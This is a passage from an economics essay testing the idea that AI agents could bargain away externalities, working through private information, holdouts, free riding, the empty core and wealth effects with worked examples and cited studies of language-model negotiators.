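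Making talks easier could even make things worse. To reach 84% of the possible gains from trade, the parties must refuse any deal whose gain is smaller than 1/4. Ausubel and colleagues calculate that with probability 7/32 the two offers reveal that such a gain exists, and the parties must refuse it anyway. People might give up at that point because another meeting is too much trouble. Agents that can reopen talks in a millisecond don't have that reason to stop, and if both sides expect a second round, they will concede less in the first.

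Building agents that don't bluff would help only if users were honest with their agents, or if the agents could find out the truth without relying on what their users said. If both agents reported their users' true reservation prices and split the difference, every worthwhile trade would go through, because the theorem applies only to parties who lie when they benefit from it. But users could still lie to their own agents. A seller with a cost of 0.4 who knows that his agent will repeat whatever he says does best to tell it 0.52. When buyers and sellers both lie this way, the outcome is the same as in the sealed-price game, with the same 16% loss.

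### Proving what a deal is worth

The cryptographic methods that Krier suggests would keep a user's data secret, but the theorem would still apply, because the broker in the proof already keeps both reports confidential. People shade their reports because the reports affect the price, whether or not anyone else sees them.

If each side could prove its reservation price, neither would have private information, and they could trade at any price between the two. But both sides would have to prove their figures. Suppose that only the seller does, and that everyone now knows his cost is 0. By the same reasoning as before, a buyer with value *v* must gain at least *v* if every worthwhile trade is to go through, so the seller must give the object away and make no profit. If he sets the price himself, he will ask for 1/2, which earns him a profit but loses half of the buyers.

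Proof might still spread without a law requiring it. A seller with an unusually high cost would gladly prove it to justify a high price. Buyers would then assume that anyone who stayed silent had a lower cost, so the seller with the next-highest cost would want to prove his, and so on. This works only if proof is easy to provide and buyers know that the seller could have offered it. It also puts pressure on people who simply value their privacy, because refusing to open their records would look like bluffing.

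The harder question is whether anyone can verify a preference at all. A factory's order book and electricity bills are decent evidence of what a night's production earns, though the owner can still argue about what he would lose by moving the work to the daytime. The neighbour's 150 has no comparable record behind it. A cryptographic proof could show that her agent calculated 150 from her sleep tracker and past purchases using an agreed formula, but not that a bad night is worth 150 to her. Once she knew that the tracker helped set her price, she would also have a reason to sleep badly. Data about people's choices are most informative when those people don't expect the data to affect what they are paid.

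Bargaining can go wrong even with perfect disclosure. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents true figures about each other and measured how they bargained. They tested ten current models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, and usually paired each model with a copy of itself. In one game, a buyer and a seller haggled over one item that was always worth more to the buyer. Some pairs knew only that a worthwhile deal existed, while others knew each other's exact reservation price.

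With six messages allowed, exact figures raised Grok 4.7's agreement rate from 80% to 100%, but the deals became very lopsided. On a scale where an even split scores 1, the average score among completed deals fell from 0.89 to 0.17, roughly the score of a 96–4 split. When the seller spoke first, it took 98.7% of the gain. Under the same six-message limit, however, seven of the ten models did better with exact figures on agreement and balance combined.

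Erdogan and colleagues also ran small auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each named one price. Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 94.6% of the possible gains when they knew only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost, but 64.1% when they knew the exact values and costs. With the exact figures, sellers asked for more above their costs, buyers offered less, and trades that would have helped both sides fell through. Disclosure had removed the obstacle described by the theorem, but the agents used the information to try to get a larger share of the gains.

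A buyer's agent may need to know that its user hopes to pay $500 but would pay up to $1,000, and the seller's agent should not learn the second figure. One solution is to give exact values only to a mediator. In a game where agents swapped several kinds of goods, a mediator that knew everything and proposed the trade with the largest total gain came close to the best possible outcome. But the experimenters had given the mediator the true values. A real mediator would have to ask users for them, and they would have a reason to lie.

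### Dividing the right

The seller in the theorem knows that he is the seller, so he always gains from a higher price. A part-owner may not know whether he will buy or sell. In *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (1987), Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer studied partners who each own a share of something that only one of them can keep, such as a farm left to two children. A partner who overstates what the farm is worth to him may end up buying the other's share at an inflated price, and one who understates it may have to sell for too little. This weakens the temptation to lie, so the partners need a smaller reward for honesty.

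Two partners whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 can reach full efficiency without a subsidy if the squares of their shares sum to at most 2/3. Equal shares give 1/2, which is within the limit, and the larger share can be as high as about 79%. Sole ownership gives 1, so full efficiency is impossible without a subsidy, as the theorem requires.

With equal shares, the partners can use a simple auction. Each submits a sealed bid, and the higher bidder takes everything and pays the other the difference between the bids. The best strategy is to bid half the square of one's value. If the values are 0.8 and 0.4, the bids are 0.32 and 0.08, and the winner pays 0.24. The loser's half share was worth 0.2 to her, so both gain. If the loser's value is 0.7 instead, she receives only 0.075 for a half share worth 0.35. She agreed to take part because she expected to gain on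 average, but she might well reject the result when she saw it.

A court could divide the right in a noise dispute by announcing that it would toss a coin unless the parties reached a deal first. They would have to agree before the toss, because afterwards one of them would own the whole right and the theorem would apply again. A neighbour who believes she is entitled to sleep is unlikely to welcome a coin toss. Cramton and colleagues also assume that both values come from the same distribution, which suits business partners better than a factory owner and a neighbour. With unequal shares, the partners need side-payments that depend on this distribution, and whoever designs the rules may not know it. Loertscher and Marx allow for different distributions, but find that when the two ranges of possible values overlap, full efficiency also requires equal bargaining power.

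Another way to soften ownership is a liability rule, under which the factory may run whenever it pays the neighbour a fixed sum in damages. Segal and Whinston (2013), in *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining*, show that bargaining under such a rule still can't be fully efficient on its own, but that it needs a smaller subsidy. The best sum is the neighbour's average loss. In the standard example, their formula puts the required subsidy at 1/24, compared with 1/6 under outright ownership. Without a subsidy, though, damages set very close to 0 or 1 produce smaller gains than giving one side the whole right. A government using this remedy would therefore need a fairly good idea of the average harm, which is the kind of knowledge that Krier says planners lack.

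### Related values, wealth and larger markets

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, a 2026 research agenda, applies the theorem to negotiations over energy-saving renovations. It argues that since the parties can't have every property at once, the useful question is which one to give up and what they would lose by doing so. One option is to take away the right to refuse, but others keep bargaining voluntary and drop one of the theorem's background assumptions.

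Ausubel and colleagues note that efficient trade may be possible when the two parties' values are correlated. A busy night at the factory probably earns more and makes more noise, so the owner's report is evidence of the neighbour's loss. A mechanism can then add side bets on what the other party will report, set so that only an honest party expects to break even. But the designer has to know exactly how the values are related, and if the relation is weak, the bets must be large. A neighbour who only wanted a quiet night could end up owing a great deal of money because the owner's report was unusual.

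The problem is worse when one side knows something that affects what the object is worth to the other. Suppose a used car is worth *s* to its owner, who alone knows *s*, and 1.5*s* to a buyer, with *s* equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. At any price *p* below 1, only owners with *s* below *p* will sell. Their cars are worth *p*/2 to them on average and so 0.75*p* to the buyer, who loses money. At prices above 1, the buyer loses even more. No trade takes place, even though every car is worth more to the buyer than to its owner, and Ausubel and colleagues show that no other voluntary mechanism without a subsidy can do better. A factory that knows how toxic its fumes are has a similar advantage over neighbours who are deciding what to charge for breathing them. Moldovanu writes in *How to Dissolve a Partnership* that this kind of hidden knowledge can also be a major obstacle to efficiency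 when ownership is divided. Verification is more promising for this kind of knowledge than for preferences, which may be impossible to measure, because a laboratory can test the fumes.

In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) drop the assumption that a person's value for the object doesn't depend on how much money she has, and find cases in which fully efficient trade is possible. In a later version, they report that this can happen with realistic levels of risk aversion, even when the parties know little about each other. This qualifies the objection for large deals, such as the sale of a house. It probably matters little for Krier's clean-air fees, because a few pennies hardly change anyone's wealth.

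Larger markets offer the best-established way around this objection. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a mechanism that McAfee published in 1992. Suppose that three buyers value an item at 10, 8 and 6, and three sellers have costs of 1, 4 and 5. All three pairs should trade, for a total gain of 14. The mechanism drops the last pair and uses its figures as prices, so the other two buyers pay 6 and the other two sellers receive 5. Nobody who trades can improve the price by lying. According to the paper, the mechanism loses at most one trade, the least valuable one, which is worth 1 in this example.

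The loss shrinks quickly as the market grows. Ausubel and colleagues report that with *m* buyers and *m* sellers, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/*m*². Cramton and colleagues cite a result for the uniform case in which six traders on each side achieve 99.31% of the possible gains. This should reassure people who want agents to buy toothpaste or book deliveries. But the result requires interchangeable goods, and a neighbour who wants a quiet night can buy it from only one factory. Adding more residents who breathe the same air doesn't help either, because they must all live with one decision, and private information does more damage as such a group grows.

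### Fifteen thousand negotiations

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on how much AI agents lose when they don't know each other's limits. It reports a tournament among five models, all since overtaken by newer ones: DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The 25 pairings each negotiated over the same 600 products from Craigslist and Amazon, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. A worthwhile deal was possible in 400 of the 600 cases.

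Each agent knew its own reservation price and could look up the product's past high and low prices. Its instructions included advice on bargaining, such as opening with an ambitious price and conceding slowly. The seller posted the first price, and the two then took turns sending messages and making formal offers for up to ten rounds. Only a formal acceptance counted as a deal, so the researchers did not have to guess whether a price mentioned in conversation was binding.

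When a worthwhile deal existed, the agents reached one about 94% of the time. Among buyers, the rate ranged from 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 98.0% for o3. The division of the gains varied much more. Averaged over its opponents, o3 took 47.2% of the gain as a buyer and 77.0% as a seller, while Gemini 2.5 Flash took 24.3% as a buyer. When o3 sold to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Flash kept 11.6%.

Hard bargaining did not generally prevent deals. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs, but it then made large concessions. Two copies of o3 closed 99.3% of their worthwhile deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and still closed the fewest. These results fit poorly with a simple version of the objection, under which the toughest agents would lose the most trades.

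Later training experiments did show the expected trade-off. Bergemann and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, on transcripts of another model bargaining with itself. When the trained model acted as a seller against GPT-4.1, its share of the gain in completed deals rose from 39% to 58%, but the proportion of worthwhile deals it closed fell from 97% to 49%. It ended up with less overall when the two figures are multiplied, as the researchers do in their rankings. A further round of training that rewarded closed deals restored the deal rate, but the model lost its larger share of the gain.

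When a worthwhile deal existed, every model accepted a loss in fewer than 1% of cases, whether buying or selling. The risk was higher when no such deal existed and the agent should have walked away. In those cases, GPT-4.1 sold below its own cost to o3 11.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 9.5% of the time, while o3 never did so when the buyer was also o3. Such a sale leaves the user worse off than no deal. It also undermines voluntary participation, because the agent accepts a bad bargain that the user could have refused.

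The high deal rate does not refute the theorem. For a Craigslist item with a posted price of $200, the experiment drew the seller's minimum from between $60 and $90 and the buyer's maximum from between $40 and $210. A fixed price of $90, which every seller would accept, would close about 89% of the worthwhile deals and capture about 98% of the gains. The theorem applies because the ranges overlap, but the loss that private information makes unavoidable is small. The deal rate also counts a missed gain of $1 the same as a missed gain of $100.

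The failures don't confirm the theorem either, because it describes bargainers who know the probabilities and choose their best strategies. These agents didn't know the sampling rule, and in some cases they didn't know when to stop. Some of the missing 6% may be due to poor play, which better models could eliminate. A closer test would draw both limits from the same known range and compare the agents' total gains with the 84% ceiling. If the agents beat that ceiling without taking losses, at least one of them must have given up an advantage that a shrewder bargainer would have kept. Users would then have a reason to switch to a shrewder agent, and the gap between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash suggests that they could gain a lot by switching.

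## The objection from holdouts and free riders

Private information makes two bargainers miss some worthwhile deals, and it can prevent nearly all worthwhile deals that need the consent of many people. Large groups also face two problems that would remain even if everyone knew what the deal was worth to everyone else. Some people may free ride, leaving others to pay for a benefit they all enjoy. The group may also never agree on how to share its gains, because some members can always do better with a separate deal.

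Whether bargaining faces holdouts or free riders depends largely on who holds the right. If 10,000 residents each hold a right to clean air, a factory needs all of them to agree, and any one of them can become a holdout, someone who withholds consent to get a larger payment. If the factory holds a right to emit smoke, the residents have to raise the money to stop it, and each would prefer to free ride on the others' contributions. In Coase's two-party examples, who held the right at the start affected only who paid, but with thousands of people it can also affect whether they reach a deal.

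### A hundred owners and one site

Suppose a developer wants a site that 100 people own in separate plots. The whole site is worth $1.2 million to the developer, and any smaller part is worth nothing. Each owner has a private reservation price, the least they would accept, and these prices are spread evenly from $0 to $20,000. They add up to about $1 million, so a sale would create a gain of about $200,000.

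If the developer offers everyone the same price, it has to satisfy the most reluctant owner, whose minimum is close to 20. A hundred plots at that price would cost about 2,000. The developer can afford at most 12 each, which about 40 of the owners would refuse, so the sale fails.

Paying each owner her own minimum would cost only 1,000, but it would give her a reason to overstate that minimum. Suppose an owner who would accept 5 asks for 15. If nobody else exaggerates, the total rises to 1,010, the sale still goes through, and she makes an extra 10. But if all the owners add 3, the total reaches 1,300 and the sale fails. Kominers and Weyl (2010) argue in *Concordance among Holdouts* that this problem arises because no single owner is likely to ruin the deal, so each can safely ask for a large part of the gain.

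Buying the plots one at a time makes holding out more profitable. A developer who has already spent 990 on 99 plots would pay up to 1,200 for the last one, because the others are worthless without it. So every owner would like to sell last. Developers sometimes avoid this by buying in secret, but Kominers and Weyl reply that all sellers would then come to suspect their land was part of a larger scheme and raise their prices. Secrecy would also conflict with Krier's hope for public records of every deal.

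Giving each owner a tougher negotiator may not help the owners. *Collective Hold-Up* (Iaryczower and Oliveros, 2022) models a buyer who bargains with the members of a group one after another. In the model, when the buyer is willing to pay a lot, strengthening the members' bargaining position causes delay and leaves them worse off.

Holdouts need not be greedy or dishonest. Kominers and Weyl, in *Holdout in the Assembly of Complements* (2012), imagine a buyer whose offers each have a 95% chance of being accepted by one of 100 sellers. If the sellers decide independently, the chance that all of them accept is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. In the land example, the developer would have to offer each owner 19, or 1,900 in total, to get those odds. An owner who refuses that price probably does value her home at more than 19, perhaps at 19.5.

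### Why more vetoes mean fewer deals

A more sophisticated procedure than a single price cannot solve this. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) considers a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement, where each person privately knows how much a yes is worth to them. It proves, under very mild conditions, that if these values are independent, the probability that the group agrees to an efficient yes goes to zero as the group grows. In one of the paper's examples, this happens even though everybody knows that yes is efficient.

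The land example shows why. As with two parties, an owner with a low minimum must gain enough from a sale that she has no reason to pretend her minimum is high. If each owner's minimum is equally likely to be any figure from zero up to some limit, the owners must receive, on average across completed sales, at least twice their true minimums. A developer who will pay no more than 1,200 can afford this only if the owners' combined true minimums average 600 or less across those sales.

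With a single owner, whose minimum could be anything from 0 to 2,000, the condition doesn't prevent any worthwhile sales. A fixed price of 1,200 brings about all of them, and the owner's minimum in those sales averages exactly 600. With 100 owners, high and low minimums tend to cancel out. The total falls between about 890 and 1,110 nineteen times out of twenty, so bringing the average down to 600 requires refusing almost every sale. The table covers the same site divided among different numbers of owners. In each case, their minimums total 1,000 on average, and everyone knows that the site is worth 1,200 to the developer.

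| Owners | Chance that a sale is worthwhile | Highest possible chance of a voluntary sale | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 68% | 41% | 85% |
| 10 | 86% | 3% | 10% |
| 100 | 99.97% | Less than one in a billion | Almost none |

These figures assume that nobody adds outside money and that each owner may refuse, and they leave the developer with no profit. No procedure could achieve higher figures, so faster messages between AI agents would not raise them.

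Assuming that owners' minimum prices are independent makes the result look somewhat worse than it would be in practice. If house prices rise across the whole district, every owner's minimum rises too, and the developer can infer this shared component from recent sales. The result concerns the rest, such as how much one family wants to stay near a grandmother.

### The bargaining club

Krier proposes several remedies for holdouts. The first is a bargaining club, in which each homeowner privately states her minimum price and software combines these into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the developer accepts, every owner gets the same price. Krier expects owners to state their minimums honestly, because overstating could kill the deal and would not raise an owner's own payment above the common price. This holds for most owners, but the highest stated minimum sets the common price. If every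 true minimum were below 10, one owner could state 12 and raise everyone's payment, including her own, by at least 2.

Even if every owner were honest, the club would have to ask for about 2,000. It would avoid a hundred long, separate negotiations, but anyone who needs 20 would still reject 12.

Grossman, Pincus and colleagues (2018), in *Second-Best Mechanisms for Land Assembly and Hold-Out Problems*, study a similar scheme that removes owners' incentive to exaggerate. Developers bid for the whole site, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Each owner's share of the payment is fixed in advance, and the sale goes ahead only if every share covers its owner's stated minimum. An owner's stated minimum can stop the sale but can't change the price, so owners can't gain by lying, alone or as a group.

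Grossman and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, no other scheme produces larger total gains than this one while preserving the right to refuse, needing no outside money and making honesty each person's best choice whatever the others do. They concede that the scheme may do little about holdouts. If two developers each bid 1,200 and the owners have equal shares, each owner is offered 12, and 40 of them veto the sale.

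Better shares would help. Suppose an appraiser estimates each owner's minimum, the estimates add up to 1,000, and the price is divided in proportion to them. Each owner would then receive 20% more than her estimate, and the sale would fail only if somebody's true minimum was more than 20% above her estimate. But even if each owner's share had an independent 95% chance of meeting her minimum, the sale would fail more than 99 times in 100.

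In 2010, Kominers and Weyl proposed a scheme that removes the individual veto. The sale goes ahead if the owners' stated minimums add up to less than the developer's offer, and each owner gets a fixed share. An owner whose figure changes the decision pays a tax equal to the harm this does to the others, which gives her a reason to state her true minimum. In the land example, the minimums total 1,000 and the offer is 1,200, so the site is sold. No single owner's figure changes that decision, so nobody owes tax. Kominers and Weyl show that such schemes approach full efficiency as the number of owners grows, provided that the owners' values are sufficiently independent. The schemes protect the owners as a group from selling for too little, but not each individual owner. With equal shares, an owner who needs 20 still has to leave for 12, and about 40 owners lose a total of 160.

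Those 40 could block the sale by acting together. If the rules accept figures above 20 and each of the 40 adds 8 to hers, the total rises to 1,320, which is enough to stop the sale. Removing any one exaggeration would still leave the sale blocked, so none of them pays the tax. *Public-Good Provision in Large Economies* (Bierbrauer and Hellwig, 2015) describes the same weakness more generally. A very large group can decide efficiently because no individual can sway the result, but coalitions can block efficient decisions. Human strangers would find it hard to organise such a coalition, but Krier's agents could do it almost at once.

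### The tax on high claims

Krier's second remedy is a tax named after the economist Arnold Harberger. Each owner regularly pays a percentage of the value she claims for her property, so an absurdly high claim soon becomes expensive. In the usual version, she must also sell to anyone who offers the amount she claimed.

Suppose the tax is 2% a year and an owner whose minimum is $10,000 considers claiming $15,000. The extra $5,000 would cost her $100 a year in tax. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that a developer will buy the site this year, the higher claim brings her only $50 on average, and she would do better to claim less than $10,000. If she thinks the chance is 10%, the higher claim brings her $500 on average, and she will exaggerate. She will claim her true minimum only if the tax rate equals her estimate of the chance of a sale. Grossman and colleagues make this criticism of a related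 tax scheme, in which choosing the rate requires a good idea of what the owners believe.

At the right rate, the tax works well in the land example. The owners claim 1,000 in total, the developer pays each owner's claim, and the sale produces the gain of 200. But an owner who wouldn't leave for less than 20 pays $400 a year, twice as much as one who would leave for 10, even in years when no developer appears. She no longer has a right to refuse and keep what she has, because she must pay to keep it. If she claims less to save tax, she risks losing her home for less than it is worth to her. Krier also suggests reducing the voting weight of owners who repeatedly make very high claims, which would take away their veto more directly.

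### Making those who veto pay

The third remedy requires any coalition that blocks a project to compensate the people harmed by its veto. Krier has in mind tenants who face higher rents and workers who face longer commutes. In the land example, the 60 owners who would gain from a sale at 12 each can be treated as the harmed group.

Those 60 would gain 360 in total, and the other 40 would lose 160. If the 40 refuse, they owe 360, or 9 each. Selling costs none of them more than 8, so they all sell, which is efficient. If the project is worth only 800 and the developer offers 8 each, 40 owners would gain 160 in total and 60 would lose 360. The 60 who would lose do better to pay the 160 and stop the project, which is also efficient.

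In this second case, however, people have to pay to stop a bad project on their own land. Anyone who hopes for a share of the 160 has a reason to invite hopeless offers and to exaggerate what she would have gained from them. The rule also depends on the 60 being able to split the bill. An owner who vetoed alone would owe 160 to avoid a loss of at most 12. Each would rather someone else vetoed it, so the bad project might go through.

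Krier accepts that better coordination might let minorities hold majorities hostage, and regards this as a problem for institutional designers. Designers have tools that work, at least when they know enough to set the shares or the tax rate. But with 100 owners whose minimums are private and independent, none of these tools can make the sale go through while leaving each owner free to refuse at no cost. Krier says his club speaks with one voice "without surrendering property rights", but in the land example it would have to surrender some of them.

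### Letting the others pay

Free riding can occur even when no one has private information. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that truly voluntary bargaining must first let people choose whether to take part. Only those who join then bargain, and in the model they do so perfectly.

Krier's example of 10,000 residents who would each lose $300 from a factory's extra smoke can illustrate the argument. Suppose the factory has the right to emit the smoke and would give it up for $2 million. If all the residents join, each pays $200 and is $100 better off. But a resident who stays out while the others pay avoids the $300 loss for free. The others would still gain by going ahead without her, even if many more residents also stayed out.

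People have a reason to drop out until only 6,667 members are left. Each of them then pays about $299.99 and gains about one and a half cents. If one more left, the rest could not raise the $2 million, so the group holds together and buys the clean air. But if joining costs two cents, staying out is best for each resident whatever the others do, and nobody joins. Dixit and Olson reach the same conclusion in their own model. Its outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs can upset the efficient one. AI agents may therefore reduce the cost of joining to almost nothing and still fail to secure a deal.

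One answer is a contract that takes effect only if all 10,000 residents sign. Each resident then knows that the deal depends on her, and she will pay $200 to avoid a loss of $300. But if one person refuses, the other 9,999 still have reason to draw up a new contract without her, and she knows it. Their threat to abandon the deal works only if they can bind themselves to carry it out. Requiring every signature also gives each resident a veto, so if only she knows her own loss, Mailath and Postlewaite's result applies again. Dixit and Olson themselves restore efficiency with a form of coercion.

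*Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) discusses other replies from defenders of Coase. One is that clean air benefits people who haven't paid for it, so property rights over it are poorly defined and the theorem was never meant to cover it. Another is that Dixit and Olson's game also has efficient outcomes, and people might coordinate on one of them.

Ellingsen and Paltseva answer with an example in which the buyer can exclude others. Two families share an island without electricity. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a cheap one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If the families bought the good cable together, each would gain 8. But if family A refuses and waits to buy access later, the two families will split the value of that access equally. Family B would then gain 4 from buying the good cable and 5 from buying the cheap one, so it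 buys the cheap one. Family A gains 10, more than it would have gained by cooperating, but the families' combined gain falls from 16 to 15.

This result depends on family A being able, at first, to ignore every offer and make none of its own. Ellingsen and Paltseva admit that the second assumption is debatable. In their larger model, the result also requires latecomers to have enough bargaining power to get a good price for access.

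People free ride less than the theory predicts. When Hong and Lim (2016) ran Dixit and Olson's game as an experiment, groups fell short of full efficiency, but by less than predicted, especially when there were more players. This is a good reason not to expect complete failure among people, but an agent instructed to keep its user's costs down might free ride more nearly as the theory predicts.

### Deals that keep coming apart

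A group may also fail to agree because every agreement gives some of its members a reason to leave. In 1981 Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen published an example with two factories, A and B, whose smoke raises the costs of a laundry, C. The factories have the right to pollute. Without a deal, A earns 3,000, B earns 8,000 and C earns 24,000. If only two of them make a deal, A and B could earn a total of 15,000, A and C 31,000, or B and C 36,000. The efficient outcome is to close both factories, which would earn the three a total of 40,000.

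The table shows one way their negotiations could cycle. In each row after the first, the firms making the new deal all earn more than they did in the row above. The three-way deal in the first row would then improve on the deal in the last row.

| Deal | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 4,200 | 11,200 | 24,600 | 40,000 |
| A and C | 5,000 | 8,000 | 26,000 | 39,000 |
| B and C | 3,000 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 39,000 |
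| A and B | 4,000 | 11,000 | 24,000 | 39,000 |

A different split would not help. To keep every pair from leaving, A and B must receive at least 15,000 together, A and C 31,000, and B and C 36,000. These sums total 82,000 and count each firm twice, so the three firms would need 41,000, but they have only 40,000. In economics, the core is the set of divisions that no subgroup can improve on, and here it is empty. Vind (1992) reports in *The Empty Core or the Empty Theorem* that Aivazian and Callen took this to mean that nobody can prove the theorem for such cases.

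*The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (Lü, 2025) proves that trading must eventually stop in a model where pairs of people swap things they own. Each swap in that model leaves everyone else's belongings untouched, but in the laundry example, each new deal between two firms can hurt the third and so give it a reason to break up the pair.

Coase replied in *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core* that the example had not changed his views. Ellingsen and Paltseva endorse a version of his argument, which is that an empty core means only that the theory makes no prediction. It doesn't show that bargaining will end badly, and the three firms might well stop at the efficient deal. The problem would disappear if the laundry held the right to clean air, because it could have both factories closed and keep the 40,000.

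Transaction costs can even stabilize an agreement. If the three firms had already made their deal and arranging a rival two-party deal cost 667 or more, some division of the 40,000 would be stable, because no pair would gain enough by leaving to cover that cost. Agents that could arrange the rival deal for a cent would remove this protection. Aivazian and Callen later countered that a three-party deal usually costs more to arrange than a two-party one, so realistic costs may do more to prevent the efficient agreement than to protect it. A contract with a heavy penalty for leaving would also stop the cycle, if all three signed it before a better offer arrived.

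The damage in this example is small unless the haggling is expensive. A deal between any pair raises the total from 35,000 to 39,000, and that increase is 80% of what the three could gain together. Holdouts are a more serious threat to Krier's proposal because they can stop a deal altogether.

### Doing without unanimity

The optimists' best reply is that most groups don't need everyone's consent. Some projects can go ahead despite some refusals. If the developer can build on any 50 of the 100 plots, an offer of 12 will attract about 60 owners, and the chance of getting at least 50 is about 98%. No one is forced to sell, and no owner can demand a fortune, because the developer can do without her plot. Kominers and Weyl analyze a similar case, in which a regulator buys radio frequencies and can then rearrange them into one block.

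Competition also works well along a route. Suppose a pipeline has to cross 20 villages and can use any one of five plots in each, so there are again 100 owners. If each owner has a 60% chance of accepting, the chance of finding at least one willing owner in every village is about 81%. Competition helps much less if the developer needs every plot on a site and can only choose between sites. At 12 per owner, the chance of buying all 100 plots on one site is so small that a million alternative sites would make no practical difference. Krier's bargaining is therefore much more likely to work for delivery trucks that can choose among many streets with a few households each than for large building sites.

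When a project needs everyone, the group can change its rule for reaching agreement. Miettinen and Vanberg model groups that bargain over how to divide a gain and find that requiring unanimity causes delays, which get worse as the group grows. Requiring all but one of the members to agree restores full efficiency in their model, because the others can leave out anyone who demands too much. This would help against owners who are bluffing, but it would not save the sale in the land example, where about 40 owners have minimum prices above the 12 that the developer can afford.

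The table shows how that sale turns out under different voting rules, assuming every owner gets the same price and votes to sell whenever that price is at least her minimum.

| Consent needed | Price per plot | Cost of the site | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All owners | About 20 | About 2,000 | No sale |
| Four-fifths | 16 | 1,600 | No sale |
| Three-fifths | 12 | 1,200 | Sale, with 40 owners losing 160 in total |
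| Half | 10 | 1,000 | Sale, with 50 owners losing 250 in total |

Kominers and Weyl cite the historian Philip Hoffman's argument that Britain industrialised before France largely because Britain required only four-fifths of owners to agree when land was combined, while France required all of them. A four-fifths rule fails in the land example partly because every owner gets the same price, and it might work if prices followed the value of each plot.

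Voting can also approve bad projects, because a vote doesn't record how much a person stands to lose. Suppose 51 owners have a minimum of 5 and 49 have a minimum of 30. The site is worth 1,725 to them, but a developer who values it at 700 can offer 6 each, win the vote and make a profit of 100. *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* (2014) points out that earlier studies favoured majority rule over unanimity but took the proposal as given. If the developer writes the proposal, it will offer only as much as it needs to win. In the table, lowering the threshold from three-fifths to half saves the developer 200, which the owners lose.

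By Rothschild's standard, bargaining should be compared with the rules people have now, so it can be worth trying even if it is imperfect. Two owners who keep their vetoes can still secure up to 85% of the possible gains, which may be better than a planner's uniform rule. Among the 100 owners, a three-fifths vote would produce a gain of 200, while a universal veto produces none. The 60 owners who benefit would gain 360 in total, more than twice what the other 40 would lose, so they could compensate them in full. But someone would have to identify the 40, and every owner would have a reason to claim to be one of them.

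## The objection from unequal rights and wealth

Even when nobody bluffs or holds out, bargaining weights people's wishes by how much money they can offer. Economists distinguish a person's willingness to pay, the most she would give to get something, from her willingness to accept, the least she would take to give it up. Coase's argument treats the two as roughly equal. When they are far apart, who starts with the legal right can determine what happens as well as who pays.

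### Two efficient outcomes

Suppose a factory gains $20,000 from a process that sends fumes into a family's home. The family would accept no less than $50,000 to live with the fumes, but it has little money and could pay at most $5,000 to stop them.

| Who holds the right | Most the other side would pay for it | Least the holder would accept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | $20,000 | $50,000 | Fumes stop |
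| Factory | $5,000 | $20,000 | Fumes continue |

Both results are efficient because the factory can't offer the family enough to give up clean air if they have it, and the family can't offer the factory enough to stop if it is running.

Adding up the gains doesn't settle whether to stop the fumes either. If clean air counts as $50,000, stopping them creates a net gain of $30,000, but if it counts as $5,000, stopping them causes a net loss of $15,000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Economic Analysis of Law*, the legal scholar Richard Posner used "efficient" to mean maximising society's willingness to pay. The family's stake is small on that measure because the family is poor.

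The starting right determines the outcome whenever the factory's gain is between $5,000 and $50,000. Better agents would not narrow this range, because the two sides in the example already know everything about each other. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) warns that agents of unequal quality could add another disadvantage.

Krier accepts much of this objection. He calls the allocation of starting rights "a constitutional choice, not a technicality", and gives the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because he needs cash now. But this example weakens Krier's claim that bargaining would protect poor districts. Suppose every family has a right to clean air. A rich family would not sell its right for less than $200,000, but a poor family would accept $55,000. A factory that gains $60,000 from its fumes would then pay the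 poor family and build next to it. The poor family would consider itself better off, but the factory would still pollute the area where people most need money.

### Separating wealth from ownership

The gap between $5,000 and $50,000 could have two causes. One is a wealth effect, since the family has little to spend and owning the right would make it richer. The other is the endowment effect, people's tendency to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. The wealth effect would be smaller for a richer family, but that family might be just as reluctant to give up what it owned.

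A researcher can separate the effect of ownership from that of wealth by asking a family with no right to clean air whether it would rather be given clean air or a sum of cash, and finding the sum at which it can't decide. Like a seller, this family ends up with either clean air or cash and pays nothing. The only difference is that it doesn't already own the clean air. If its answer is $30,000, then $20,000 of the gap comes from ownership and the other $25,000 from wealth.

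In this case, correcting the endowment effect would not change the original result. The factory's $20,000 gain is still more than the family can pay and less than the $30,000 the family would want for giving up clean air.

The same figures require a strong wealth effect. A family that took the $30,000 would be exactly as well off as if it had chosen clean air, so it would then pay the full $30,000 to get clean air. Without that money, it would pay only $5,000. An extra $30,000 of wealth therefore raises its offer by $25,000, or about 83 cents per extra dollar. That is believable for a family with no savings and a sick child, but not for most people and most goods.

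### Mugs, chocolate and health

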